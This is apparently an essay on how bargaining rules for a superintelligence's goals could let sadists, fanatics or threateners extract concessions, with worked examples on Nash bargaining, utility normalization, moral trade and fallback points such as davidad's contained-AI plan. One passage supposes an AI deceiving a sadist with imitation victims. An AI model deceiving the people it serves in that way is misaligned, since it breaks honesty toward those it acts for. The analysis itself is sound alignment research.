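Suppose the outcomes are the same as in Case B, but if talks fail, the AI leaves the universe empty, which is worth 0 to everyone. Because failed talks no longer lead to a terrible lottery, the ordinary parties will reject any deal worth less than 0 to them. The lesser punishment can therefore have a probability of at most 1 in 101.

Under the weighted Nash solution, the punishment has a probability of about 0.01 percent. The sadists get nothing from heaven and lose nothing if the talks fail, so the majority has to offer them something. The majority gives up 1 percent of its own gain, and the punishment is so bad for ordinary parties that even a very small probability of it uses up that 1 percent.

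| Solution | Case A: resources for the project | Case B: outcome | Case C: chance of the lesser punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Nash | 3% | Lesser punishment for certain | 0.01% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 51% | Lesser punishment 99.7%, heaven 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Egalitarian, at face value | 68% | Lesser punishment 99%, maximum 1% | 1% |
| Weighted sum, at face value | None | Heaven for certain | None |

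The change of fallback makes a huge difference, but it doesn't bring the punishment down to zero in any of the first three rows. How much suffering follows also depends on whether the percentages are probabilities or shares of resources. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that when a party's utility is proportional to money spent, the Nash solution is indifferent between splitting a budget and tossing a weighted coin for the whole of it. By the same reasoning, it is indifferent between a 0.01 percent risk that everyone suffers the lesser punishment and the certainty that 0.01 percent of all resources go towards inflicting it. The gamble would probably lead to no punishment, while the split would certainly lead to some. On Bostrom's figures, a ten-thousandth of the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10<sup>19</sup> biological humans, so the difference would matter a great deal to a designer who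 wanted to avoid an s-risk.

### Adding up utilities instead

The weighted sum gives the best results in the table and needs no disagreement point, but its result depends on how people's utilities are put on a common scale. In Case A, if each sadist's utilities counted 200 times as much, maximising the sum would devote all the resources to the project. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi shows that any compromise that respects unanimous preferences amounts to maximising some weighted sum. So people who agree to add up utilities can still disagree about the scale, which determines whose wishes prevail.

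MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, look for a scale that gives every party an equal say. Their preferred method rescales each party's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. They reason that a party indifferent between all options has no influence on the sum of utilities, and that a party's influence grows as its utilities get further from uniform. If distance is measured in the ordinary way, parties whose utilities are equally far from uniform have equal variance.

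In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg objects that this could give one person control of everything. He imagines Bob, who wants exactly one option and considers all the others equally bad. Suppose there are *N* options with equal weight, and Bob scores his favourite 1 and the rest 0. His average score is 1/*N*, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is √(*N* − 1)/*N*. Rescaling his utilities to a standard deviation of 1 puts his favourite *N*/√(*N* − 1) above every other option, which is almost exactly √*N*. That gap is about 10 with 100 options and about a million with a trillion.

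An ordinary person likes many options and dislikes many others. If half the options are excellent for her and half are terrible, her rescaled scores are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. If eight billion such people all think Bob's option is terrible, their combined gap is 16 billion. Bob outvotes them once √*N* exceeds 16 billion, which requires more than about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> options. If the others' scores were spread evenly from worst to best, he would need about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

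Bob has the same total spread as everyone else, but he concentrates his on a single option, while other people use theirs to distinguish among a vast number of options that may never be chosen. This wouldn't matter much for a person choosing among a few dozen acts, but an AI could have far more options. Cederborg describes a class of possible successor AIs in which each person has a delegate with anywhere from 0 to 10<sup>20</sup> votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates would produce about 10<sup>40</sup> designs.

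Cederborg says that two related methods, which equalise average differences instead of variances, have the same flaw. They are more vulnerable, because Bob's advantage grows with *N* instead of with the square root of *N*. He would need only about 16 billion options under one method and 32 billion under the other.

### Whether it matters how we count the options

Cederborg argues that counting the options differently wouldn't help. However one counts them, an ordinary person has many options close to the best and many close to the worst, while Bob has only one that he likes. This is true, but the size of Bob's advantage depends on how much weight that one option has.

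Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that adding exact copies of an option can change the result when we equalise variances. Suppose there are 100 options and Bob's favourite is 10 units above the rest. If we add 99 copies of the favourite that Bob likes just as much, the gap falls to 2, even though what the AI can do and what anybody wants haven't changed. Armstrong also worries that irrelevant details, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected, can multiply the options in the same way.

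MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord require a measure that assigns each option a weight. They suggest using the probability that a decision-maker would give the option before learning anything about the world. Armstrong agrees in his follow-up, *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, that a measure makes the problem of copies less serious. If Bob's option has a weight of *m*, his advantage is about 1/√*m*. With a weight of one in a million, his advantage would be 1,000, enough to outvote only about 500 ordinary opponents.

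The measure would have to give Bob's option a weight of at least 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> to stop him from outvoting eight billion people. No measure can do this for every option if there are more than about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> distinct options, because the weights must add up to 1. Favouring simple options wouldn't help much. If each extra binary digit in an option's description halved its weight, Bob would win if his favourite took at least 68 digits to describe, which is about as much information as nine typed characters and far less than an exact specification of an AI would need.

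So there would always be some possible Bob who could take control, although a suitable measure might stop the actual one. It is also doubtful that anyone like Bob exists. Even an obsessive usually prefers a near miss to a complete failure, and that preference would reduce his advantage. Cederborg admits that it is hard to predict what such an unusual mind would want. Bob might want something harmless, but the method would give him just as much power if he wanted everyone else to suffer.

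The zero-one rule instead scores every party's worst option 0 and its best option 1. This solves the problem of Bob, because his favourite would count for no more than anyone else's. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the rule because it gives too much influence to theories that divide almost everything into two categories. They give the example of Sophie, who has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1 percent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Under the zero-one rule, she may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, because the lie scores as badly on the theory that forbids lying as ten billion lives of agony do on the utilitarian theory.

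The rule also fails in Case B. The maximum punishment is so terrible that the gap between it and the other outcomes takes up nearly all of an ordinary party's scale from 0 to 1. Heaven scores 1 and the lesser punishment scores 0.9999. The majority's combined objection to the lesser punishment then counts for about 0.0001, while the sadists' preference for it counts for 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, or 60 times as much, so the sum chooses the lesser punishment. Although no lottery is involved this time, the mere possibility of a much worse outcome makes the majority's preference for heaven look weak. Armstrong suspected that a scale anchored to the worst possible outcome would invite extortion, but here it benefits sadists who aren't trying to extort anything.

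### Victims without a seat

All these formulas consider only the parties' utilities. Suppose that in Case A, instead of building a monument, the sadists want to create new minds and torture them in a distant galaxy. If the ordinary parties don't care about those minds, they still score the project 0, and the sadists still score it 0.5. Weighted Nash therefore still gives the project about 3 percent of the resources, and Kalai-Smorodinsky still gives it 51 percent. With 3 percent of the supercluster, the sadists could torture 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> biological humans at once. For the parties, the deal is a Pareto improvement on the lottery.

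Making an empty universe the fallback would reduce the harm but not prevent it. The sadists would still get 1 percent of the resources under the weighted Nash solution, in proportion to their numbers. Maximizing the sum of utilities wouldn't protect the victims either, because the sum doesn't include the victims' utilities.

It would be hard to protect the victims by giving them a say in the bargain, because the bargain itself determines which minds will exist. Designers would have to choose in advance which of countless possible minds to represent. They couldn't wait to see who came into existence, because by then the AI would already be carrying out the agreement.

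The new minds have no seat in the bargain, so they depend on how much the existing parties care about them. Suppose the ordinary parties cared enough to score a universe devoted entirely to this torture at −100 instead of 0. With an empty universe as the fallback, the torturers would then get 0.01 percent of the resources under weighted Nash, instead of 1 percent.

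## Whether the other parties would pay to prevent the suffering

If suffering takes few resources to create and nearly everyone hates it, the people who hate it should be able to offer the few who want it something else instead. This is the strongest reply to the argument because it starts from the argument's own premise. A sadist with a tiny share of the future has little to give up, so the others should need few resources to compensate him.

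### The price of a substitute

Suppose a sadist controls 0.1 percent of all resources, and each party uses its own share as it likes if talks fail. A future without suffering would be worth 1 to the others. The sadist plans to create suffering that is 100 times as bad, per unit of resources, as the others' projects are good. The others would lose 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

The sadist also likes monuments to himself, but only half as much as suffering per unit of resources. He would be as content with 0.2 percent of all resources for monuments as with 0.1 percent for suffering, so the others can give him a further 0.1 percent on condition that he creates no suffering. They lose 0.001 this way and avoid a loss of 0.1. If they give him slightly more, he gains too.

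The deal can work even if the sadist finds the substitute much less satisfying than suffering. If suffering is *k* times as bad per unit as the other parties' projects are good, they gain as long as the substitute is more than 1/(1 + *k*) as satisfying to the sadist. If *k* is 100, that threshold is about 1 percent.

| How satisfying the substitute is, per unit | Share the sadist needs | Cost to the others | Net gain to the others |
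|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1/10 | 1% | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| 1/50 | 5% | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| 1/101 | 10.1% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1/1,000 | 100% | 0.999 | No deal |

The least the sadist would accept doesn't depend on how bad the suffering is. Even if it were a million times as bad as the others' projects are good, an extra 0.1 percent of everything would make up for losing half his satisfaction. But worse suffering lets him demand more. With *k* at 100, the others would give him up to 10.1 percent of everything. If his bargaining weight is 0.001, the weighted Nash solution gives him 0.21 percent, close to his minimum of 0.2 percent. If he had the same weight as all the others combined, he would get about 5 percent, more than fifty times his original share.

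### The case for moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) studied exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the world is better for it. In another, Rebecca and Christopher are about to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns on gun control, but agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. They still disagree about guns, but they can trade because they both value Oxfam's work.

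Ord thought the main practical obstacle was trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, and it is even harder for her to know whether he would have given up meat anyway. A value bargain would largely avoid both problems, because the AI would carry out the agreement and a correct extrapolation would show what the sadist would have done if offered nothing in return.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applied similar reasoning to the far future. He imagined deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals. If each side has an even chance of winning everything, each expects 50 points out of 100. But the welfarists could offer to remove only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. They could also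 replace some animals with robots or simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik guessed that each side might value this compromise at about 60 points.

Tomasik also suggested that people who care most about suffering could give up stars and planets to persuade others to use software that doesn't suffer, even if it takes slightly more resources to run. In both cases, the suffering is a side effect. The ecologists want wildlife and the software's owners want useful work, so they may lose little if the suffering stops. A sadist would lose the thing he wanted, so these examples are only weak evidence that he would accept a deal.

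MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader case for trade in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They compare a moral minority to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can acquire most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, provided this was cheap. Two groups might also each get nearly everything they wanted by dividing space, with one building a conventional utopia in the Milky Way and the other filling more distant galaxies with as much well-being as possible.

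They expect much smaller gains from compromise if most people's preferences are linear in resources, so that twice as many galaxies are always twice as good. Suppose two religions each want as many temples as possible to their own god. No temple serves both, so every star one religion gains is a star the other loses. Some groups could share a "hybrid good", such as a society of minds that are both blissful and wise. But if each group's ideal use of resources is very specific, a compromise would probably achieve little by either group's standard. Linear preferences might become more common as people get richer and satisfy their other wants.

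The deal with the sadist produces a large gain, even though everyone's preferences in the example are linear, because the others care about what he does with his share. The two religions, by contrast, want only more temples of their own. When the sadist switches a unit of resources from suffering to monuments, the others avoid a loss of 100 and can compensate him with just one more unit.

### Sadists who will not sell

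The deal fails if the sadist values only suffering, because no number of monuments would make up for less of it. He might still trade one kind of suffering for another. If he cares only about the total and the others care most about how long each victim suffers, both sides might prefer many short ordeals to a few long ones, an outcome the others would consider less bad even though the suffering would continue.

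If the parties' interests are exactly opposed, they can't make that trade, because no deal would leave both sides better off. They stay at the disagreement point, and if the sadist can spend his share on suffering there, he will. Exact opposition seems unlikely between people, since even very cruel people usually want some things for themselves that nobody else minds.

A sadist may also already have all the harmless things he wants. Suppose a man owns a galaxy and has no use for another, but still wants to torture one enemy. Offering him a thousand more galaxies won't persuade him to spare the enemy. Great wealth can make a sadist harder to buy off, especially if his cruelty needs very few resources. Linear preferences would help, because a man who valued each extra galaxy as much as the last could always be offered another.

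Some sadists might prefer a gamble to a guaranteed share. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size, and so would rather have a 50 percent chance of all matter than a guaranteed half. A sadist who valued one enormous hell in this way would value a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling everything a thousand times as much as a guaranteed thousandth. If the fallback were a lottery, he would therefore demand far more to give up his chance than he would to give up a guaranteed share. Tomasik thinks agents with such preferences are rare.

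People who punish on principle may be the hardest to compensate for giving up the punishment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* predicts that fanatics would reject moral trade, as they reject other compromises. Tomasik notes that offering people money to violate a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another. A man who thinks God wants heretics punished might refuse any number of galaxies but accept a permanent public declaration that the heretics were wrong. Even if the offer of a bribe angered him, his delegate would still accept any trade he would favour on reflection. The talks would fail if, on reflection, he still thought nothing could make up for letting the heretics go free.

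### Imitations without victims

For some sadists, the best substitute might be a convincing imitation of a victim, which screams and begs but feels nothing. With *k* at 100, a deal would be possible if the imitation were even slightly more than 1 percent as satisfying as a real victim.

People who only look sadistic, such as Buhler's bullfighting fan, should accept one readily. Someone who enjoys power over others may need only obedience.

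Genuine sadists are a harder case, because they would probably refuse an imitation of suffering. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* suggests some signs that a person cares about suffering itself. He may ignore targets that he thinks have preferences but can't feel, such as a chatbot, and he may want to see the suffering or otherwise be certain that it happened. A purely spiteful person might accept a machine that had goals but no feelings, because he could still frustrate its goals. A punisher who wanted a particular heretic to suffer would gain nothing from an imitation.

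If the AI deceived a sadist into believing that the imitation was real, it would satisfy only his wish for the experience of being cruel. A delegate who represented him as he would be if he knew the facts would also know about the deception. A sadist who wanted only the experience could agree to the imitation and ask the AI to erase his memory of agreeing, but one who wanted somebody to suffer would have no reason to agree.

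People who aren't sadists can also care whether something is real. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know there were predators in his woods even if he never saw them. Dennett said he would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". But a person who finds a substitute less satisfying may still accept it if he gets enough of it.

The imitation would also have to be free of suffering. Tomasik suspects that robot animals would probably still suffer somewhat in order to function. In the worked example, the sadist spends twice as many resources on the substitute as he would have on suffering. If each unit of imitation caused half as much suffering as the original, the total would stay the same and the others would gain nothing from what they gave up. If it caused a hundredth as much, their loss from suffering would fall from 0.1 to 0.002. That would be a very good deal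 for them, though the remaining suffering could still be astronomical.

Imitations might strengthen the taste for cruelty. Buhler cites a 2017 study in which repeated exposure to violent video games predicted everyday sadism later on, though this doesn't prove that the games caused it. A sadist whose tastes got worse couldn't break an agreement that the AI enforced, but the change would be a reason for concern if the parties could renegotiate.

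Other people may object to imitations even if nobody suffers. Mulert (2025) argues in *Contextual negation by moral opposition* that a simulation of wrongdoing can be more acceptable when its context explicitly affirms the values that the real act would violate. On this view, using a robot to simulate rape never meets that condition and is always wrong. Suppose the others think that a unit of resources spent on imitations is as bad as a unit spent on their own projects is good. They then lose 0.003 under the deal instead of 0.001, still far less than the 0.1 they would lose without it. The deal would fail only if they objected much more strongly or refused to authorise imitations whatever the alternative.

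### When few people care about the victims

The other parties will give up resources to prevent the suffering only if they care enough about it. In the original example, where monuments are half as satisfying as suffering, they must think that a unit of resources spent on suffering does more harm than a unit spent on their own projects does good. They might easily think so if the victims were their neighbours, but not if the victims were artificial minds in a distant galaxy.

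A minority with enough resources could prevent all the suffering without help from anyone else. Suppose 1 percent of people care about the victims as much as in the original example and control 1 percent of resources. They would have to give up a tenth of their share, and the deal would still be well worth it to them. But if only one person in ten thousand cared, the group would control just 0.01 percent of resources and could prevent only a tenth of the suffering, even if they gave up everything.

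*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons why people might not intervene to stop cruelty elsewhere. They may doubt that digital minds can suffer, value the independence of other societies more than the welfare of distant strangers, or want to avoid a costly war. The last two reasons seem weaker when people can bargain with the sadist, since a voluntary deal doesn't violate anyone's independence or require a war. Extrapolation might also correct false beliefs about which minds can suffer, but it wouldn't necessarily make people care about those minds.

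### When payment encourages cruelty

Ord worried that moral trade could reward bad behaviour. For example, someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. A similar incentive could arise in a value bargain. Suppose an art lover controls 0.1 percent of resources and comes to value each unit spent on suffering twice as much as a unit spent on art. To prevent the suffering, the others must now give him enough to devote at least 0.2 percent of all resources to art, which doubles his wealth by his old standards.

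The art lover couldn't bluff perfect delegates, so he would have to actually change his preferences. If the deal then failed, he would create the suffering. Ord thought such incentives were unlikely to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that did more harm than good. But once the designers had fixed the rules of a value bargain, the delegates might have to keep accepting each deal that looked profitable, even if the prospect of payment had created the sadists. Designers could instead count only the preferences people had before they learned about the bargain.

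In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that groups could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce things that others hate unless the others pay. Unlike genuine sadists, these groups would have had no reason to commit to harm if they hadn't expected payment. Paying a sadist prevents suffering he would otherwise create, but a known policy of paying threateners gives people a reason to make threats. If someone acquires sadistic preferences in order to be paid, he will create suffering unless he is paid, but a known policy of paying such people gives others a reason to do the same.

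Even a few executed threats could undo the gains from trade. In the worked example, the others gain 0.099 by buying off the sadist. If threateners then used 0.1 percent of all resources to cause equally bad suffering, the others would lose 0.101. The damage could be greater if goods have limited value and bads don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with better values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. They are unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last, and they say they haven't studied the problem closely. MacAskill still considers moral trade a good reason for optimism about the future, but only if s-risks are set aside, which he calls "a big caveat".

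## Choosing a different disagreement point

How much a sadist can demand in return for giving up suffering depends on what will happen if the others refuse. Yudkowsky and Cederborg both reject the random-dictator baseline, so the designer of a value bargain needs another fallback. Judging a candidate requires knowing what it guarantees an ordinary party, what it gives a sadist, and who gains leverage from it. Every fallback gives someone leverage, because the people who lose least when talks fail can hold out longest.

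### Majority rule

If the majority decides whenever talks fail, the 1 percent who are sadists in Cases A and B get nothing. The other 99 percent already agree on heaven, so they have no reason to offer anyone anything, no matter how terrible a hell the sadists want.

This protection has a drawback when the majority is the danger, as with Cederborg's united 51 percent who would mildly like to hurt the other 49 percent. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* connects that example to the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which requires a rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. The 51 percent win every such vote, so an AI following such a rule must do what they want. A version of the criterion that lets people vote on lotteries gives the same result, because the winning "lottery" produces the majority's favourite outcome for certain.

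In ordinary politics the criterion is fairly harmless. As Cederborg points out, a majority that barely cares about persecuting its neighbours won't risk a civil war to do it, and most constitutions would make it difficult. A majority with an irresistible AI would face neither obstacle. Extrapolation could also make solid majorities more common, especially if many people want to share the majority's values for their own sake.

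A majority in favour of hell seems unlikely. In the survey by Althaus and colleagues, no more than about a quarter of respondents in any country consistently supported creating one. But under this fallback, the majority needn't believe in hell, and its victims needn't make up 49 percent of the population. A mild dislike of a group that makes up 1 percent is enough, and a majority with such a dislike is much easier to find.

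Small groups can also regain their power when the vote is close. Suppose two blocs of 49.5 percent want different futures and the remaining 1 percent are sadists. Either bloc can win with the sadists' votes. The blocs could compromise with each other, but each will prefer to deal with the sadists if the sadists ask for less than the rival bloc does. A two-thirds requirement would make this harder, but the designer would then have to decide what happens if no option gets two thirds, which again means choosing a disagreement point.

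### The world without the AI

Designers could instead limit the AI to actions that leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it. The researcher known as davidad proposed something like this in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), which outlines a plan called Safeguarded AI. Under this plan, people would keep a superintelligence contained and use it only to produce plans for limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, along with proofs that the plans meet a safety specification. Davidad thought such projects should come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens, and suggested a Nash bargain with a random dictator as the fallback.

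Cederborg objected in the comments that fanatics would dominate this bargain. Davidad replied that the dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. Hurting heretics is not such an improvement, because the heretics would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

This makes a large difference. Score a world without the AI 0 for everyone and heaven 1 for ordinary parties, and suppose for now that sadists don't mind heaven. An ordinary dictator would choose heaven, and a sadistic one could not push anyone below 0. With 1 percent sadists, the lottery is worth at least

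0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

to an ordinary party, instead of −0.01 in Yudkowsky's calculation. In Case A, the weighted Nash solution would give the sadists' monument 1 percent of the resources instead of 3 percent, and it would no longer matter how terrible a hell they had wanted.

If the guarantee covers only expected utility, a sadistic dictator could choose a gamble with a 1 in 101 chance of the lesser punishment from Case B and heaven otherwise. The guarantee would allow this because the gamble is worth exactly 0 to an ordinary party. The overall chance of the punishment would be about 0.01 percent, the same as when the fallback is an empty universe. A guarantee that nobody will actually end up worse off would rule out the gamble, but hardly any large project could honour it.

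The other gap is that torturing new minds would make no existing party worse off unless those parties cared about them. Davidad also wanted improvements "from a depersonalized well-being perspective", which would close this gap if designers counted the new minds' suffering. The plan's limited tasks and built-in shutdown timer would also reduce the danger by keeping most of the resources in space out of the bargain.

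### When no improvement remains

Real sadists and punishers may well object to heaven for other people. In reply to davidad, Cederborg imagined two men, Gregg and Jeff, who are both deeply committed to hurting heretics but define heresy differently. Everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them. If the AI cured a stranger's cancer, Gregg or Jeff would think the world was worse because a heretic's life had improved. Jeff would likewise object if the AI cured Gregg. So no action that helps anybody is a Pareto improvement. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* goes further and calls the proposal incoherent, arguing that whatever a powerful AI did in a large population, even if it did nothing, would make things worse for someone.

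A single punisher and a single unwilling victim can be enough to leave no powerful AI acceptable to everyone, if the punisher won't accept one that spares the victim and the victim won't accept one that doesn't. Cederborg concedes that this works only if no offer would win such people over, even one of more influence over the far future. But a punisher only has to prefer a world with no AI to the best world he could get from any AI that spares heretics, which doesn't require infinite utilities.

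A commenter who doubted the argument described a fanatic and nine heretics with a machine that can make twenty cakes. The fanatic dislikes a heretic getting a cake as much as he likes getting one himself. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and everyone is better off. The commenter argued that a large enough surplus can compensate people for gains by those they hate, and that fanatics and heretics already trade in ordinary life.

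The reply works for one fanatic, but it weakens quickly as the number of fanatics grows. Suppose a resentful person gains 1 for each unit of resources he receives and loses *r* for each unit that anyone else receives. To be no worse off, he needs at least *r*/(1 + *r*) of the resources the AI hands out. If several such people also resent one another, each needs that share.

| Loss per unit that others receive (*r*) | Share each resentful person needs | Number of such people who would need everything |
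|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1/10 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 1/100 | 0.99% | 101 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000,001 |

In the last row, people who resent a stranger's gain only a millionth as much as they enjoy their own would leave nothing for anybody else, even if they made up one in 8,000 of the world's population. Resentful people who share a creed and resent only outsiders are easier to satisfy. With 101 of them and *r* at 1/100, outsiders could keep up to about half. The calculation also assumes that resentment grows with the total that others receive. Someone who cares only about how well the average outsider lives would ask for far less.

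### Whether absolute objections should count

The same commenter doubted that an absolute objection would survive extrapolation, because heretics go unpunished today and a man who tolerates that should also tolerate an AI that leaves them unpunished. Cederborg answered that the man objects to who is in charge. Many people think that an armed police officer who ignores a shooting has failed in a serious duty. They also think that some failures make a person unethical whatever else he does, and that unethical people must not decide the fate of the world. A man who applies these common ideas to an AI with the power to punish every heretic will prefer a world without that AI. The commenter eventually agreed that this argument works against a no-superintelligence baseline.

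The commenter then suggested a new baseline, in which the AI exists but does nothing. The punisher could no longer object to the AI's existence, since it would exist either way. Cederborg replied with a slightly different punisher, who doesn't consider an AI to be in charge of anything if it never acts. This punisher would accept inaction and reject everything else.

A single person who held such a view after reflection could block any agreement. Perhaps nobody would hold it, but designers would have to be confident of that for all eight billion people.

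Designers may prefer to ignore such objections, as Cederborg observes economists already do. An economist who calls a tax reform a Pareto improvement doesn't consider readers who want heretics to burn and would hate to see them get richer. This causes no trouble in a debate about taxes, because those readers have no veto. A rule that permits only Pareto improvements gives them one, so designers who want to ignore them must say which preferences they are removing from the bargain.

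If no improvement exists and the AI therefore does nothing, humanity loses whatever good the AI could have done, but the AI causes no astronomical suffering. Attempts to fix the rule are more dangerous. Cederborg expects that designers who changed the rule until it allowed some action would give the most power to punishers who are barely willing to compromise, because everyone else would need their consent and they would demand the most in return.

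Excluding people from the calculation is no safer for them. In the exchange with davidad, Cederborg considers a bargain between only two people, a punisher who regards half of humanity as heretics and an altruist who wants everyone to live as well as possible. Suppose the altruist judges a world by its average welfare, the best possible life scores 100, and the average without the AI would be 20. The two could agree to raise the non-heretics to 100 and lower the heretics to just above −60, since the average would still exceed 20. If people expected a disaster without the AI and put that average at −20, the heretics could fall almost to −140.

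### An empty future, or more of the same

In a discussion of deep democracy, a researcher who had helped build a moral parliament that used Nash bargaining said the parliament's results were very sensitive to the default. Parties who were happy with the default had disproportionate power, and under some plausible defaults the parties rarely found a deal better than the default.

If the disagreement point is an empty future, a sadist has almost no bargaining power, as in the Case C calculation. But people who think it would be better if no more sentient beings came into existence have a great deal, because they get what they want if talks fail. They may accept no other outcome.

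A default of "more of the same" favours people who like the world as it is. Suppose 1 percent of people want the stars left alone and would rather keep the default than let anyone settle more than a fifth of them, even with generous compensation. The other 99 percent want to settle them all. If each side's utility changes in proportion to the number of stars settled, the weighted Nash solution is to settle 99 percent of that fifth, or 19.8 percent of the stars. About four fifths of the stars are then left alone, as the 1 percent want, although they have only a hundredth of the bargaining weight.

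These people are harmless, but a sadist can benefit from the same default. He may value some of the misery that already exists in the world. An AI that ended malaria would then leave him worse off, and the others would have to compensate him for the lost suffering, even though he never caused it.

Making the default worse doesn't solve the problem, because a bad default is worse for some parties than for others. The researcher gave an example with two worldviews, one concerned with suffering everywhere and one concerned only with its own surroundings. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first worldview and 10 to the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6. Multiplying the two values gives 20 for A and 24 for B, so the Nash solution selects B. Now suppose the default is the worst possible outcome, which is 10,000 units below the status quo for the first worldview but only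 2 below it for the second. Option A's product becomes 10,002 × 12 = 120,024 and option B's becomes 10,004 × 8 = 80,032. The solution switches to A, which is worth less to the first worldview, because the default is so much worse for that worldview than for the second.

John agreed that defaults were a problem when so many people had to share a decision. He expected designers would have to sacrifice some people's interests to make the method workable, or else give up one of its desirable properties.

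### Gauthier's proviso

A designer could also try to remove from the disagreement point only what people gain by harming one another. The philosopher David Gauthier used such a baseline when he tried to derive morality from a bargain among self-interested people. Under what he called the Lockean proviso, nobody may come to the bargain with an advantage gained by making others worse off, unless they had to do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Gauthier measured "worse off" against what a person would have had without any interaction, roughly as if the others didn't exist.

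Suppose two castaways live on an island that grows ten baskets of fruit. The stronger man takes all ten, then beats the weaker one until he grows five more. Both would gain if the beatings stopped and the weaker man worked willingly. A bargain that started from the beatings would reward the stronger man for them, so under the proviso the two must bargain as if the beatings had never happened. The stronger man may still start with the original ten baskets, because he would have had them if he had been alone on the island.

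In a value bargain, the proviso protects ordinary parties well. A sadist's fallback is to be alone with nobody to torture, so the others have nothing to fear from it. But the proviso gives leverage to people who would do well on their own, while small children and people who need constant care would start with almost nothing. It also restricts only how people treat those they intend to cooperate with, so it doesn't protect minds that a sadist might create later, or anyone else with nothing to offer.

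A sadist seems to have little reason to accept this baseline. Gauthier argued that people who make threats would not carry them out if talks failed, because doing so would be against their own interests. That is true of strategic threats, but a sadist wants the harm itself. Gauthier also thought that rational people would agree in advance to give up threats, since carrying them out leaves both sides worse off, but hurting an enemy doesn't leave a sadist worse off.

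A sadist might accept the proviso if he had to choose without knowing whether he would be the torturer or the victim. But Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, and a sadist who knows he has power would prefer a baseline that lets him use it. The designer of a value bargain could impose the proviso without the sadist's consent, but would then be relying on the moral judgement that people shouldn't profit from cruelty, which the sadist rejects.

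### Bargaining without threats

Bargaining theorists have also looked for rules that don't reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, examines the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, which applies to games where players can pay each other and measure every outcome in money. For two players, it splits the game into a cooperative part, in which both players score the average of their two payoffs, and a competitive part, in which each player scores half the amount by which their payoff exceeds the other's. Each player receives the best possible cooperative score plus the score they can guarantee themselves in the competitive part.

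For example, suppose Alice and Bob sell hot dogs. If both go to the beach, Alice makes $100 and Bob makes $50. If Bob goes to the airport instead, Alice makes $200 at the beach and Bob still makes $50. Together they can make $250, so each has a cooperative score of $125. Because Alice is the better seller, the competitive part adds $25 to her score and subtracts $25 from Bob's. She ends up with $150 and Bob with $100, so she pays him $50 to stay away from the beach.

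This seems reasonable for hot dogs, but Diffractor shows that under the same formula, players gain by inventing ever nastier ways to hurt each other. A player who acquires an option that he doesn't care about, but that his opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. To prevent this, Diffractor gives up the principle that more options can never hurt a player. In the game of chicken, for instance, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well because everyone else has to swerve. If he gains a steering wheel, the others can demand that he sometimes swerve.

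Diffractor's proposed fix is a "kinder" fallback. Each player's fallback must be the best response to the other's, chosen for its own sake and not to improve the player's bargaining position. The players then split any further gains equally. A later rule in the same series goes further. In the simple case where one player can act and the other can only pay, the payer gives the actor just enough to leave him as well off as if he had done what he liked best.

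To see whether these rules help against a genuine sadist, suppose a victim would pay $1,000 to avoid a harm. A threatener would lose $10 by inflicting it, while a sadist would enjoy it as much as receiving $100. The table shows what each would gain from the deal.

| Rule | Threatener | Sadist | Sadist, if the victim would pay $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | $495 | $550 | $500,050 |
| Kinder fallback, then an equal split | $0 | $550 | $500,050 |
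| Payment of only what the other gives up | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The kinder fallback stops the threatener completely, because inflicting the harm was never his best response. It has no effect on the sadist, who would inflict the harm if talks failed and so gets exactly as much as he did under the CoCo value. He still gets more when the harm would be worse for his victim.

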